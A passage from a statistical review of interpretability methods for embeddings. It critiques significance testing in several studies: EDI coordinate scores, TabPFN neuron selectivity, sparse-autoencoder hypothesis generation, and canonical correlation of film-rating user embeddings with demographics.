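To check the scores, they trained classifiers on the top-scoring coordinates, adding one at a time until the accuracy reached 95% of that of a classifier trained on all 768. The last three columns of the table show how many coordinates this took.

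| Property | Highest EDI (BERT) | Accuracy with all coordinates (BERT) | Needed, BERT | Needed, GPT-2 | Needed, MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.9987 | 99.25% | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | 0.9405 | 99.75% | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Voice (active or passive) | 0.9722 | 100% | 30 | 1 | 263 |
| Intensifier ("surprisingly easy") | 0.8911 | 99.25% | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Synonymy | 0.8751 | 74.0% | 392 | 26 | 7 |
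| Control | 0.3683 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Negation was one of the clearest results. Thirteen coordinates scored 0.8 or more, and the 100 lowest-scoring coordinates together reached only 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. (The 1s in the control row mean nothing, because a single coordinate can guess as well as 768.)

However, a high score does not show that a coordinate is reserved for its property. The top 25 coordinates for tense also predicted negation with 91.0% accuracy. Among the sets chosen for other tasks, the control's 25 coordinates predicted tense best, with 91.5% accuracy. Those coordinates had ranked highest for telling apart unrelated sentences in random order, so they are close to an arbitrary selection. Tense must therefore be readable from many different sets of coordinates in BERT.

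Sentence length is a possible confounder. The passive sentence in a voice pair is usually longer than the active one, and the negated sentence has an extra word. If a sentence's first token has an unusual value on some coordinate, averaging over n tokens gives that value a weight of 1/n, so the averaged coordinate varies with length. This might be why a single GPT-2 coordinate was enough for voice. Adding a neutral word to the shorter sentence of each pair would test whether length explains the result.

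The synonymy result is weak evidence about BERT. In "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing", nothing determines which sentence should come first. Swapping them reverses the sign of every difference between their embeddings, so there is no consistent shift for a test to detect, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge. The classifier's score of 74% is surprising, because it should be about 50% if the order is random. The language model that wrote the pairs probably tended to order them in some way, such as putting the more common word first.

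### Uncorrected p-values inside a score

Karwa and Singh left their p-values uncorrected for multiple tests because they used them to weight coordinates, not to accept or reject hypotheses. This is sound for a ranking. Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the same number, which shifts every −log p by the same amount, and the rescaling to between 0 and 1 removes the shift.

But they also describe coordinates as significant or not, and for that claim the correction matters in principle, though it would hardly change the result for negation. With 1,000 pairs and roughly normal differences, a coordinate passes Bonferroni's threshold for 7,680 tests if its average shift is at least about a seventh of the standard deviation of the differences. Because such small shifts count as significant at this sample size, the classifiers' accuracy is much better evidence.

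A larger problem is that the rescaling can make a weak result look strong. For synonymy, the Wilcoxon test found no significant coordinate, yet the highest EDI was 0.8751. Mutual information and the regression weight can together contribute at most 0.4, so at least 0.475 came from a p-value that was not significant. This can happen if the rescaling is done within each property, because the smallest p-value then becomes 1, however large it is. If so, EDI scores can rank coordinates for one property, but they can't be compared across properties, such as 0.88 for synonymy with 0.89 for intensifiers.

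The control is also odd because all 768 coordinates had the same p-value, which is why the highest EDI there stayed below 0.4. Random pairs should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 38 of the 768 below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction would make them all equal by raising each to 1, but that conflicts with the statement that no correction was used.

### Neurons against diagnostic codes

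*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) does correct for the number of tests. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as a person's grandmother. The paper looks for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that takes a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. Each row was a visit to a hospital emergency department, and the model predicted four outcomes, such as whether the patient would be admitted. TabPFN has 12 layers with 192 coordinates each, so the paper compares N = 2,304 neurons with C diagnostic codes. The codes in the results are the broadest kind, single letters such as V for transport accidents.

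For each neuron i and code j they computed the mutual information, then the share of neurons that do at least as well on that code:

p_tail(i, j) = (number of neurons whose mutual information with j is at least that of i) / N.

Two scores follow from it:

surprisal(i, j) = −ln p_tail(i, j)

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / Σ surprisal(i, c), summed over all C codes.

Surprisal is high if few other neurons match neuron i on code j. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total surprisal that comes from code j, so it would be 1 for a perfect grandmother cell.

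Each score needs a p-value. For surprisal it is p_tail itself. For selectivity, Knauer and Rodner assume that if there is nothing to find, a neuron's rank on each code is random and independent of its ranks on the others. Each surprisal then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that one of C such numbers makes up a share s or more of their sum is (1 − s)^(C−1). With two scores for each of N × C pairs there are 2NC tests, and the corrected p-value is

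p = min(1, 2NC × min[ p_tail, (1 − selectivity)^(C−1) ]).

For each outcome, they reported the pair with the best combination of the two scores. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals. For example, a surprisal of 6.13 corresponds to a rank of 5 out of 2,304, since −ln(5/2,304) = 6.13.

| Outcome predicted | Code | Surprisal | Rank among 2,304 neurons | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
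| Intensive care within 12 hours | Q (congenital malformations) | 6.13 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | V (transport accidents) | 5.80 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | V | 5.80 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome (death or intensive care) | V | 7.74 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four are significant. The last row has the highest surprisal possible and a p-value of 1.00, which is no accident. The smallest value p_tail can take is 1/N, for the neuron that ranks first. Multiplying by 2NC gives

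2NC × 1/N = 2C,

which is 48 for 24 codes and would be 2 even for a single code. The surprisal term can therefore never pass the correction. Adding neurons doesn't help, because the multiplier grows as fast as the smallest p-value shrinks. Knauer and Rodner note that the selectivity effectively determines which results are significant.

Surprisal can rank candidate neurons, but it gives no evidence that the top one is related to the code, because p_tail compares a neuron with other neurons and not with chance. Every code has a top-ranked neuron, even a code assigned to patients at random.

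### What dependence does to the selectivity test

The results then depend on the formula for selectivity, which assumes independence. Knauer and Rodner concede that this assumption ignores the structure of both the network and the codes. Neurons in neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, and diagnoses occur together.

The assumption can produce a false positive. Suppose there are 18 codes, and a quarter of the neurons carry little information about patients and so rank in the bottom quarter on 17 of the codes. Their surprisal on each of these codes averages 0.14, or about 2.3 in total. Suppose also that the last code is so rare that its ranking is pure noise. A low-information neuron that ranks seventh on it has a surprisal of 5.80 there and a selectivity of about 5.80 / (5.80 + 2.3) = 0.71. The formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.00005. But each of the 576 low-information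 neurons has a 7 in 2,304 chance of ranking in the top seven, so an average of 1.75 of them would rank there by chance.

Whether this happened with TabPFN is unknown, but the two significant results are the kind it would produce. Congenital malformations are probably rare among emergency patients, and the strongest pairs for most outcomes involved the same code, V. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence for interpretable neurons in TabPFN.

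Significance also depends on the number of codes compared. A selectivity of 0.47 is significant with 24 codes, but 16 codes require 0.61. The published p-values are consistent with 16 to 20 codes per outcome, presumably because some codes were missing from the smaller samples. With all 24 codes, the neuron for death in hospital, which had a selectivity of 0.53, would also have been significant.

Knauer and Rodner report that their search also beat two kinds of sparse probe, which select the neuron that best predicts each code. But the comparison used surprisal and selectivity, and the search had already checked those scores for every pair of neuron and code, so no other method could have done better.

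### Shuffling the labels and keeping the maximum

A permutation test can correct for many coordinates without assuming that they are independent. The max-statistic version works as follows for one attribute:

1. Compute the correlation of every coordinate with the attribute and note its absolute value.
2. Shuffle the attribute values among the items, leaving the embedding as it is.
3. Recompute the correlations of all the coordinates and record only the largest absolute value.
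4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 999.
5. For each coordinate, count the shuffles whose recorded maximum is at least as large as the coordinate's real correlation. Its corrected p-value is (1 + this count) / (B + 1).

If the attribute is unrelated to the embedding, the test produces a false positive only when the largest real correlation is in the top 5% of such maxima. This happens 5% of the time, so the test controls the family-wise error rate at 5%.

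Bonferroni gives the same guarantee but has less power when coordinates are correlated, because it adds up the error chances of all the tests as if no two false positives ever occurred together. If two coordinates are near-copies, a chance correlation between the attribute and one of them also appears in the other, and Bonferroni counts it twice. Shuffling the attribute leaves every item's embedding intact, so near-copies remain near-copies in every shuffle and raise the maximum barely more than one coordinate would.

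The gain depends on how much the coordinates overlap. For 768 coordinates and 300 items:

| How the coordinates behave | Correlation needed, Bonferroni | Correlation needed, max-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Like 50 independent groups of copies | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| All copies of one coordinate | 0.23 | 0.11 |

In the middle row, a coordinate whose true correlation is 0.2 has about a 58% chance of passing the max-statistic threshold and a 30% chance of passing Bonferroni's. The max-statistic test also needs fewer shuffles. It can reach a corrected p-value of 0.001 with 999, while Bonferroni needs at least 15,359 to reach even 0.05.

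To test several attributes at once, a researcher shuffles the labels among items, keeping each item's set of labels together, and records the largest correlation across all coordinates and attributes in each shuffle. This also preserves the overlap between labels. Chance correlations with a rare label can be much larger than those with a common one, and the rare label would then set the threshold for all labels. To avoid this, the researcher can first convert each correlation to its own p-value, then record the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

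The same method works for both searches above. For sentence pairs, instead of shuffling labels, one can swap the two sentences in a randomly chosen half or so of the pairs, using the same swaps for all 768 coordinates, and record the most extreme W. For TabPFN, one could shuffle code V among the patients, leave the other codes alone, and record the highest selectivity for V that any neuron reaches. Low-information neurons would keep their low ranks on the other codes, so the coincidence calculated above would also occur in the shuffles and raise the threshold.

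*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls correlation with labels the most direct way to find task-relevant features but says it suffers critically from multiple testing. To control the false discovery rate, the paper proposes knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations among them but have no link of their own to the label. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a large enough margin.

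### Why the winning correlation is too large

A corrected p-value can show that the best coordinate is related to the attribute, but the correlation reported for it will still be too high on average. Each measured correlation is the true one plus sampling noise, and picking the largest of many favours coordinates whose correlations the noise happened to increase.

Suppose an attribute is spread evenly over 768 uncorrelated coordinates, so that its true correlation with each is 1/√768 = 0.036. With 300 items, the noise in each measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.058, and the largest of the 768 measured correlations is typically near 0.22, six times the true value. One coordinate would then seem to stand out even though all are equally related to the attribute.

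Measuring the chosen coordinate again on held-out items removes the inflation. The noise in the new sample is unrelated to the noise that led to the coordinate being chosen, so the new correlation averages 0.036. The correction for multiple tests is also smaller because it only has to cover the coordinates retested on the new sample, and a single coordinate needs no correction.

Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. If a researcher splits 300 items in half, the single confirming test on 150 items needs a correlation of 0.16, which is still below the 0.23 that a Bonferroni correction requires with all 300. But the search also runs on only 150 items, so it is more likely to pick the wrong coordinate. The held-out items also have to be independent of the others, and they no longer provide a valid test once someone changes the search after seeing the result.

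### Hypotheses tested on held-out texts

HypotheSAEs, the method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), includes this kind of confirmation. It searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict a target, such as the number of clicks on a headline, and tests sparse autoencoder features instead of embedding coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct an embedding from a few active features. Because only a few features can be active for any one text, each tends to respond to a single recognisable concept. In symbols, for an embedding e,

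z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂)) and ê = W₂z + b₃,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the squared distance between e and ê. The target plays no part in this.

Movva and colleagues used embeddings with 1,536 coordinates and three datasets. Headlines contains pairs of headlines for the same article, and the task is to predict which one got more clicks. Yelp contains restaurant reviews with star ratings, and Congress contains speeches from 2005 to 2007, labeled with the speaker's party. The autoencoders had 288 features for Headlines, 1,024 for Yelp and 4,096 for Congress.

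They chose among the features using the lasso, a regression whose penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until 20 features were left. A language model, GPT-4o, then compared texts that activate each feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and wrote a short description of the difference to serve as a hypothesis, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

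A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marked whether each description applied to each held-out text. The held-out sets contained 4,400 pairs for Headlines, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech excerpts. Movva and colleagues fitted one regression of the target on all 20 descriptions and counted those with p below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. They did the same for three other methods: BERTopic, which groups texts into topics; NLParam, which labels the neurons of a small network trained on the target; and HypoGeniC, which uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

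| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

If none of the 60 hypotheses had been true, an average of 0.15 would have passed this threshold, so chance cannot explain the 45 that did. Movva and colleagues also generated 100 hypotheses for Congress instead of 20, and 33 were significant. When they controlled for 300 phrases that earlier research had identified as typical of one party, 28 of the 33 remained significant.

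The 15 hypotheses that failed may still be true. A regression on all 20 descriptions tests what each adds to the other 19, so two descriptions of the same concept can both fail. A description can also pass when it has little relation to the target on its own. "Discusses economic growth" is one of the 15 significant hypotheses for Congress, but the share of Republicans is only 0.01 higher among speeches that discuss economic growth than among the others. It passed because it is related to the target when the other descriptions are held constant.

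### What the held-out test covers

The held-out test applies to the written description, not the autoencoder feature, so the result can depend on which description is used. Movva and colleagues wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 features on Yelp and compared the most and least accurate. One feature's best description, about billing disputes and refunds, explained 10% of the variance in ratings on held-out reviews. A vaguer description, about the restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%, which was not significant.

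They also prove that a description can't predict the target much worse than its feature if it matches the feature closely. Let S be the difference in the target's average between texts with and without the feature (or the description), with the target scaled from 0 to 1. The two values of S differ by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the feature, share without the description).

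The bound is too loose to replace the test. On Yelp, the best descriptions had a median F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.79. At that score, δ is at least 0.21, and 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses for Headlines have a difference below 0.21.

A held-out sample protects against chance findings only if it doesn't overlap with the training data. Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both, since the website had used some headlines in several experiments. For the congressional speeches, they kept all excerpts from one speech on the same side of the split and used only one excerpt per speech in the held-out set. But each member of Congress gives many speeches, all with the same party label, and these could fall on both sides. A habit of a few members who speak often can therefore look like a habit of their party and hold up in the held-out set. With only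 about 535 members, the effective sample size for a question about party is far below 12,000. Keeping all of a member's speeches on one side would test whether the hypotheses hold for new speakers.

A correlation caused by a confounder also passes a held-out test, because the confounder is in the new sample too. The strongest Republican marker in Congress was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", and the next two were about committee hearings and the scheduling of Senate votes. Republicans had the Senate majority in those years, and the majority runs the Senate's business. The same phrases would probably have marked Democrats two years later. Headlines is better protected because the website showed the competing headlines to randomly chosen readers, so differences between audiences cannot explain the clicks. A headline that mentions surprise may still differ from the competing headline in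 other ways.

Researchers who know the confounder can include it when they select the features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step accepts any statistical model, and uses one that conditions on variables the researcher names. For Congress, one such variable could be whether the speaker held a leadership post.

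The max-statistic test could replace the held-out sample for the autoencoder features, but it would be impractical for the descriptions because it would have to repeat the selection and writing after every shuffle. One run on Congress took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, so 999 shuffles would take about 300 hours and cost about $1,300. Another option is to skip the selection step. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses autoencoders trained on an outside collection of texts. It tests their features together, using methods for large numbers of hypotheses, without first filtering them by the outcome.

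The published software's default settings differ from those in the paper. According to its documentation, *HypotheSAEs* (Movva, Peng and colleagues), the software selects features by Pearson correlation by default, whereas the paper used the lasso. Correlation is computed for each feature separately, so the 20 selected features can be near-duplicates. The default significance level is 0.1 after Bonferroni correction, twice the paper's.

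## Demographic attributes in film-rating embeddings

People's film ratings are related to their age and gender, so an embedding trained only on ratings may encode both. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, tested this by embedding 6,040 users of a film website and correlating the embeddings with the users' gender, age and occupation. Instead of testing coordinates one at a time, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the direction in the embeddings and the direction in the attributes that correlate most strongly. Because CCA searches over so many directions, it also finds correlations in noise, so its result is hard to interpret without knowing how strong those correlations would be.

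### Embeddings trained on ratings alone

The dataset, MovieLens 1M, contains about a million ratings of about 3,900 films on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings cover roughly 4% of the possible pairs of user and film.

Guo and colleagues started with random vectors for every user, every film and each of the five ratings. Training adjusted these vectors so that real combinations of user, rating and film scored higher than invented ones. The score multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

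S = Σᵢ uᵢ × rᵢ × fᵢ,

where u is the user's vector, r the rating's and f the film's. The trained vectors predicted held-out ratings with a root-mean-square error of 0.88 points. For untrained vectors the error is 1.26, according to a companion paper, *EXTRACT* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023). A follow-up, *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025), gives the user vectors 50 coordinates.

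The attributes form a second matrix, with one row per user and a column of zeros and ones for each category. A 30-year-old woman has a 1 under "female" and "25–34" and a 0 in every other gender and age column. CCA fits one set of weights to the coordinates and another to these columns.

Training on ratings put the demographic information into the embedding. The user vectors began as random numbers, and a classifier predicting gender from these untrained vectors scored 50%, the same as guessing. It scored 73% on the trained vectors. The 2025 paper also reports that the canonical correlations were about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the data as after 5.

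### The correlation that noise produces

A canonical correlation is never negative, because CCA can always reverse the weights on one side. In a finite sample it is almost never zero either. Suppose that the embedding is pure noise. For a single attribute, the best mixture of p random coordinates over n users explains about p/n of the variance, which is a correlation of √(p/n). CCA also chooses the best mixture of q attributes, and this adds about √(q/n):

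top correlation on noise ≈ √(p/n) + √(q/n).

For the film users, n is 6,040 and p is 50. The 2025 paper lists nine attribute columns, which two genders and seven age groups already fill, although it also names occupation. Every user has exactly one gender and one age group, so one column in each set is redundant and q is effectively 7. The formula gives

√(50/6,040) + √(7/6,040) = 0.091 + 0.034 = 0.125.

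Adding MovieLens's 21 occupations raises q to 27 and the formula's result to 0.16. The formula slightly overstates the average for such small sets of attributes. The average is closer to 0.12 for gender and age, and 0.15 with occupation. By comparison, the chance correlation between a single coordinate and a single attribute over 6,040 users is around 0.01.

The short formula fails when p or q is large relative to n. A more accurate version is

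√[(p/n)(1 − q/n)] + √[(q/n)(1 − p/n)],

which rises to 1 when p + q reaches n. Geometry explains why. A column of n numbers is a point in a space with n dimensions. All the mixtures of p coordinates form a flat p-dimensional space within it, and all the mixtures of q attributes form a q-dimensional one. If p + q is greater than n, the two must share at least a line, just as two planes through the same point in a room do. On that line, a mixture of coordinates is identical to a mixture of attributes, so their correlation is 1. (Subtracting the averages removes one dimension, so this actually happens slightly sooner.)

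The 2025 paper uses a small example, with four users, four attributes and three coordinates, to explain the sizes of the matrices. CCA would return a correlation of 1 for almost any numbers in these matrices.

The next table applies the more accurate formula to the datasets in the 2023 and 2025 papers.

| Embedding | Attributes | Items | p | q | Top correlation on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
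| Film users | Gender, age | 6,040 | 50 | 7 | 0.12 |
| Film users | Gender, age, occupation | 6,040 | 50 | 27 | 0.16 |
| word2vec words | Position in WordNet | 25,781 | 300 | 20 | 0.14 |
| word2vec words | Suffixes | 15,342 | 300 | 81 | 0.21 |
| SBERT sentences | Concepts mentioned | 2,458 | 384 | 47 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI sentences | Concepts mentioned | 2,458 | 1,536 | 47 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 sentences | Concepts mentioned | 2,458 | 4,096 | 47 | 1.00 |

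A canonical correlation of 0.5 would be strong evidence in the first row but no evidence in the last three rows. The 2025 paper omits the correlations for Llama 2 because of the size of that model's embeddings. Those correlations would have been 1 for both real and shuffled data.

### A hundred shuffles

To test their correlations, Guo and colleagues shuffled the pairing of attribute rows and users 100 times. The real pairing gave a higher correlation than every shuffle, so they rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level.

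With 100 shuffles and none that match the real result, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.0099, so the claim barely holds. This is the smallest p-value that 100 shuffles can give. So few shuffles also leave the true p-value uncertain. A result with a true p-value of 0.03 would beat all 100 shuffles about 5% of the time. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain*, a brain-imaging paper, ran CCA on 10,000 shuffles, which allows p-values down to 0.0001.

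CCA also has to choose new weights for every shuffled dataset. It chose the weights for the real data to maximize the correlation, so the shuffled correlations are a fair comparison only if CCA maximizes them in the same way. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* describes computing a new set of canonical correlations for each shuffle as the general practice.

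If Guo and colleagues had reused the weights from the real data for each shuffle, the test would have been worthless, because pure noise would almost always have appeared significant at the 1% level. Correlations with fixed weights would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√6,039 = 0.013, and the highest of 100 would seldom exceed 0.04. CCA on pure noise produces a correlation of about 0.12, which would be higher than all 100 shuffled correlations.

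The weights were almost certainly refitted for each permutation. The 2023 paper says the test statistic was recalculated each time, and it defines that statistic as the highest correlation over all possible weights. The size of the reported correlations supports this reading. In the 2025 paper, the first few canonical correlations for the film users were about three times as high as the shuffled ones. With fixed weights, the ratio would be above ten, because the shuffled correlations would average about 0.01 in size, while even an embedding unrelated to the attributes would score 0.12 on the real pairing.

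The ratio also gives a rough estimate of the correlations, which both papers show in charts. Three times the noise level is about 0.35 if the attributes were gender and age, and 0.45 if they included occupation. The shuffled correlations should have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a real correlation of 0.35 would be more than 30 standard deviations above their average. The evidence is therefore much stronger than a p-value of 0.0099 suggests. Reporting the average and spread of the shuffled values would have shown this without more shuffles.

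Any other step that used the attributes must also be repeated on each shuffle. A 2017 study of depression first picked the brain-connectivity features that correlated most with patients' symptoms, then ran CCA on those features in the same patients. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* points out that testing only the CCA step probably makes the p-values too low, and repeats both the selection and the CCA on each of 1,999 shuffles. A researcher who kept the 10 user coordinates most related to age before running CCA would also need to repeat that selection on each shuffle.

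### Components after the first

After finding the first pair of directions, CCA repeatedly finds the pair with the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, until it has as many pairs, or components, as the smaller set has variables. The 2023 paper compares each component's correlation with the correlation of the same rank in the shuffled data. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) show in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* that this comparison is valid only for the first component.

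Suppose the first component is real and the embedding contains nothing else about the attributes. The second correlation in the real data is then the highest that CCA can find in the remaining noise. Shuffling destroys the first component too, so the second correlation in the shuffled data is only the second highest that CCA can find in noise. For the film users with gender and age, the highest correlation in the remaining noise averages about 0.114, and the second highest in the shuffled data about 0.106. A meaningless second component therefore passes the test much more often than it should.

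Winkler and colleagues remove the components already tested before they shuffle. To test the second component, they remove the first pair of directions, shuffle what is left, refit CCA and record the highest correlation. They continue in order and stop at the first component that is not significant. Each component's final p-value is the largest among its own and those of earlier components, so a weaker correlation can't be significant when a stronger one isn't. This also controls the family-wise error rate without further correction.

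In simulations with 100 items and unrelated sets of 16 and 20 variables, ordinary shuffling produced at least one false positive 18.3% of the time, against a target of 5%. The stepwise method did so 4.7% of the time, but it works only if the larger set keeps the directions that CCA left unpaired. When Winkler and colleagues dropped those directions in their simulations, the error rate rose to 91%. For the film users, CCA pairs 7 of the 50 directions with gender and age and leaves 43 unpaired.

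Guo and colleagues (2025) take their published attribute weights from the second component. They highlight positive weights for women and for the age group that starts at 18, together with embedding coordinates 34 and 10. This would suggest a contrast between films that young women rate highly and films that other users rate highly.

But the signs of the weights in a canonical component are arbitrary, as Winkler and colleagues note, because reversing all the weights on both sides leaves the correlation unchanged. The "male" and "female" columns are also redundant, so adding the same number to both weights shifts every user's total equally and doesn't change the correlation. Only the difference between the two weights is therefore meaningful, and a positive weight for "female" could come with a larger one for "male".

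Whether coordinates 34 and 10 are special depends on how the embedding was trained. The multiplicative score above combines each coordinate of a user with the same coordinate of the film and the rating, so rotating the vectors would change the predictions, unlike with word2vec. But the 2025 paper reports computing its correlations for film users from vectors trained with an additive score, the distance between u + r and f. If that is straight-line distance, rotating all three vectors together doesn't change the score, so the coordinate numbers are arbitrary.

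### Word vectors and sums of attribute vectors

Guo and colleagues applied the same CCA test to word2vec vectors. They compared the vectors with a 20-coordinate embedding trained on WordNet relations, such as "a cat is a kind of animal", and with MorphoLex, a database of word roots and suffixes. In both comparisons, the first canonical correlation was higher for the real pairing than for any shuffled one. They used only 50 shuffles for the suffixes, so the smallest possible p-value for that comparison was 1/51, or about 0.02.

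Their second method tests whether an embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute. The embedding of 50-year-old women, for example, should be close to a vector for "50" plus a vector for "female". In symbols,

û = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ,

where aⱼ is 1 if the item has attribute j and 0 otherwise. They estimated the vectors xⱼ by least squares from all items except one, predicted the missing item's embedding, and checked whether the closest real embedding was the right one. For the film users, the items were the average embeddings of demographic groups.

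| Items | Attributes added up | Error, real | Lowest error, shuffled | Right match, real | Best match rate, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 groups of film users | Gender, age | 0.47 | 1.11 | 79% | 14% |
| 241 groups of film users | Gender, age, occupation | 17.87 | 18.90 | 23% | 8% |
| 278 words | Roots, suffixes | 38.85 | 44.06 | 33% (in top ten) | 8% |
| 1,000 simple sentences | Subject, verb, object | 100.14 | 335.65 | 99.5% | 0.4% |

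The errors are comparable only within a row. All four results beat every shuffle, but by very different margins. The embeddings of simple sentences such as "The cat sat on the mat" are very nearly sums of their parts. For the film users, adding occupation leaves an error only 5% below the best shuffle's error.

A third measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The predictions from gender and age scored 0.998, and the shuffled ones scored 0.965 to 0.990. The shuffled scores are high because the group averages all resemble one another, so even a prediction for the wrong group points in nearly the right direction. As with a canonical correlation, the raw score is hard to interpret without the shuffled scores for comparison.

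The 2025 paper extends this test to more realistic sentences, taken from dialogues about tasks such as finding a film, and repeats it at different stages of BERT's training. The paper concludes that additive structure increases steadily with training, but its scores on shuffled data don't support this. The last column below gives the improvement over shuffled data as a share of the maximum possible improvement, (real − shuffled)/(1 − shuffled).

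| Training steps | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Right match in top five | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 55% | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 55% | 0.52 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 48% | 0.49 |

Nearly all of the increase in the share of possible improvement comes in the first 20,000 steps. After that, the cosine rises, but so does the shuffled cosine. The early increase is less clear in the matching test, where the untrained network already found the right match 44% of the time, compared with about 4% for shuffled data.

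The same problem affects the comparison of layers. In SBERT, a version of BERT trained to produce sentence embeddings, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 at the last layer, which the 2025 paper describes as an abrupt drop in additive structure. The shuffled cosine also falls there, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the share of possible improvement declines much less, from 0.66 to 0.56.

### What the ratings reveal about one user

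The canonical correlation shows that demographic information is linearly readable from the user embeddings. However, a correlation across 6,040 users can be far beyond chance and still be too weak to predict any one user's demographics well. For example, a correlation of 0.35 explains 12% of the variance.

The sums of attribute vectors provide even less information about individual users. With 14 groups, each average covers about 430 users, and averaging removes most of the differences among them. So gender and age can predict a group's average embedding well even if they predict a single user's badly.

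In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues tested predictions for individual users. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, then trained logistic classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were right 73% of the time for gender, about 72% for identifying younger users, 68% for older users and 59% for occupation. If the values along the classifier's direction are roughly normal, 73% for gender corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 among all users, close to the estimate from the shuffles.

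An accuracy of 73% on balanced data is less of a threat to privacy than it may seem, because about 72% of MovieLens users are men and labelling everyone a man would be right almost as often. Suppose the classifier is right for 73% of women and 73% of men. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly label 204 of the 280 women but also label 194 of the 720 men as women, so almost half of the users it labelled as women would be men. An advertiser could still use these labels to reach an audience with more women in it. A classifier that accounted for the real proportions, or used the ratings directly, might do better.

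### Which attribute carries the signal

The CCA test treats gender, age and occupation as one block. Each shuffle moves a user's whole row of attributes, so the null hypothesis is that none of them is related to the embedding. If only gender were related to it, the test would still give p = 0.0099.

The classifiers give fairly strong separate evidence for gender and for age, but not for occupation. Students tend to be young and retired people old, so a classifier could reach 59% for occupation by detecting age. Adding occupation to the sums of vectors gave a small improvement, but this does not show that the embeddings encode occupation separately, because the shuffles in that test also broke the links with gender and age.

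To test occupation separately, one could run CCA between the embedding and the occupation columns, and shuffle occupations only among users of the same gender and age group. The shuffled datasets would preserve the link between occupation and age, so a higher correlation in the real data would suggest a further link between occupation and ratings. MovieLens records age in broad bands, so age differences within a band could still contribute to that correlation.

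A more common approach is to remove the linear effects of gender and age from both sets of variables before running CCA, as a partial correlation does. Winkler and colleagues warn that ordinary shuffling is then invalid, because the adjustment makes the rows depend on one another. In their simulations with 20 adjustment variables, the false-positive rate was 97% with 100 items and 7.7% with 1,000. The error should be slight with 6,040 users and only seven adjustment variables. For smaller samples, they provide a corrected method.

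In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues also tried to erase the information. They found the direction that best separated men from women, removed it from every user's vector, and repeated this ten times. Accuracy in predicting gender fell from 73% to 54%, while the error in predicted ratings rose only from 0.88 to 0.93. For age, accuracy fell from 72% to 62% and the rating error rose to 1.01.

Ten rounds remove up to ten of the embedding's 50 dimensions, along with whatever else those dimensions encode about a user's taste, so these results don't necessarily mean that the rating predictions depend more on age than on gender. Removing ten random directions would show how much of the extra error has nothing to do with gender or age.

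## Word scales compared with human ratings

Semantic projection fixes a direction without using the ratings, unlike canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the direction that best fits the attributes. To test whether word vectors contain information about the sizes of animals, a researcher draws a line from words such as "small" to words such as "large", finds each animal's position along it, and correlates these positions with people's ratings of the animals' size. The method fits no weights to the ratings, so overfitting does not inflate the correlation, but the correlation does depend on which words define the line.

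### Building a scale from opposite words

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used three seed words for each end of a scale. For size, these were "small", "little" and "tiny" at one end and "large", "big" and "huge" at the other. They subtracted each small word's vector from each large word's vector and averaged the nine differences. If d is the resulting direction and w is an item's vector, then

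position = (w · d) / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

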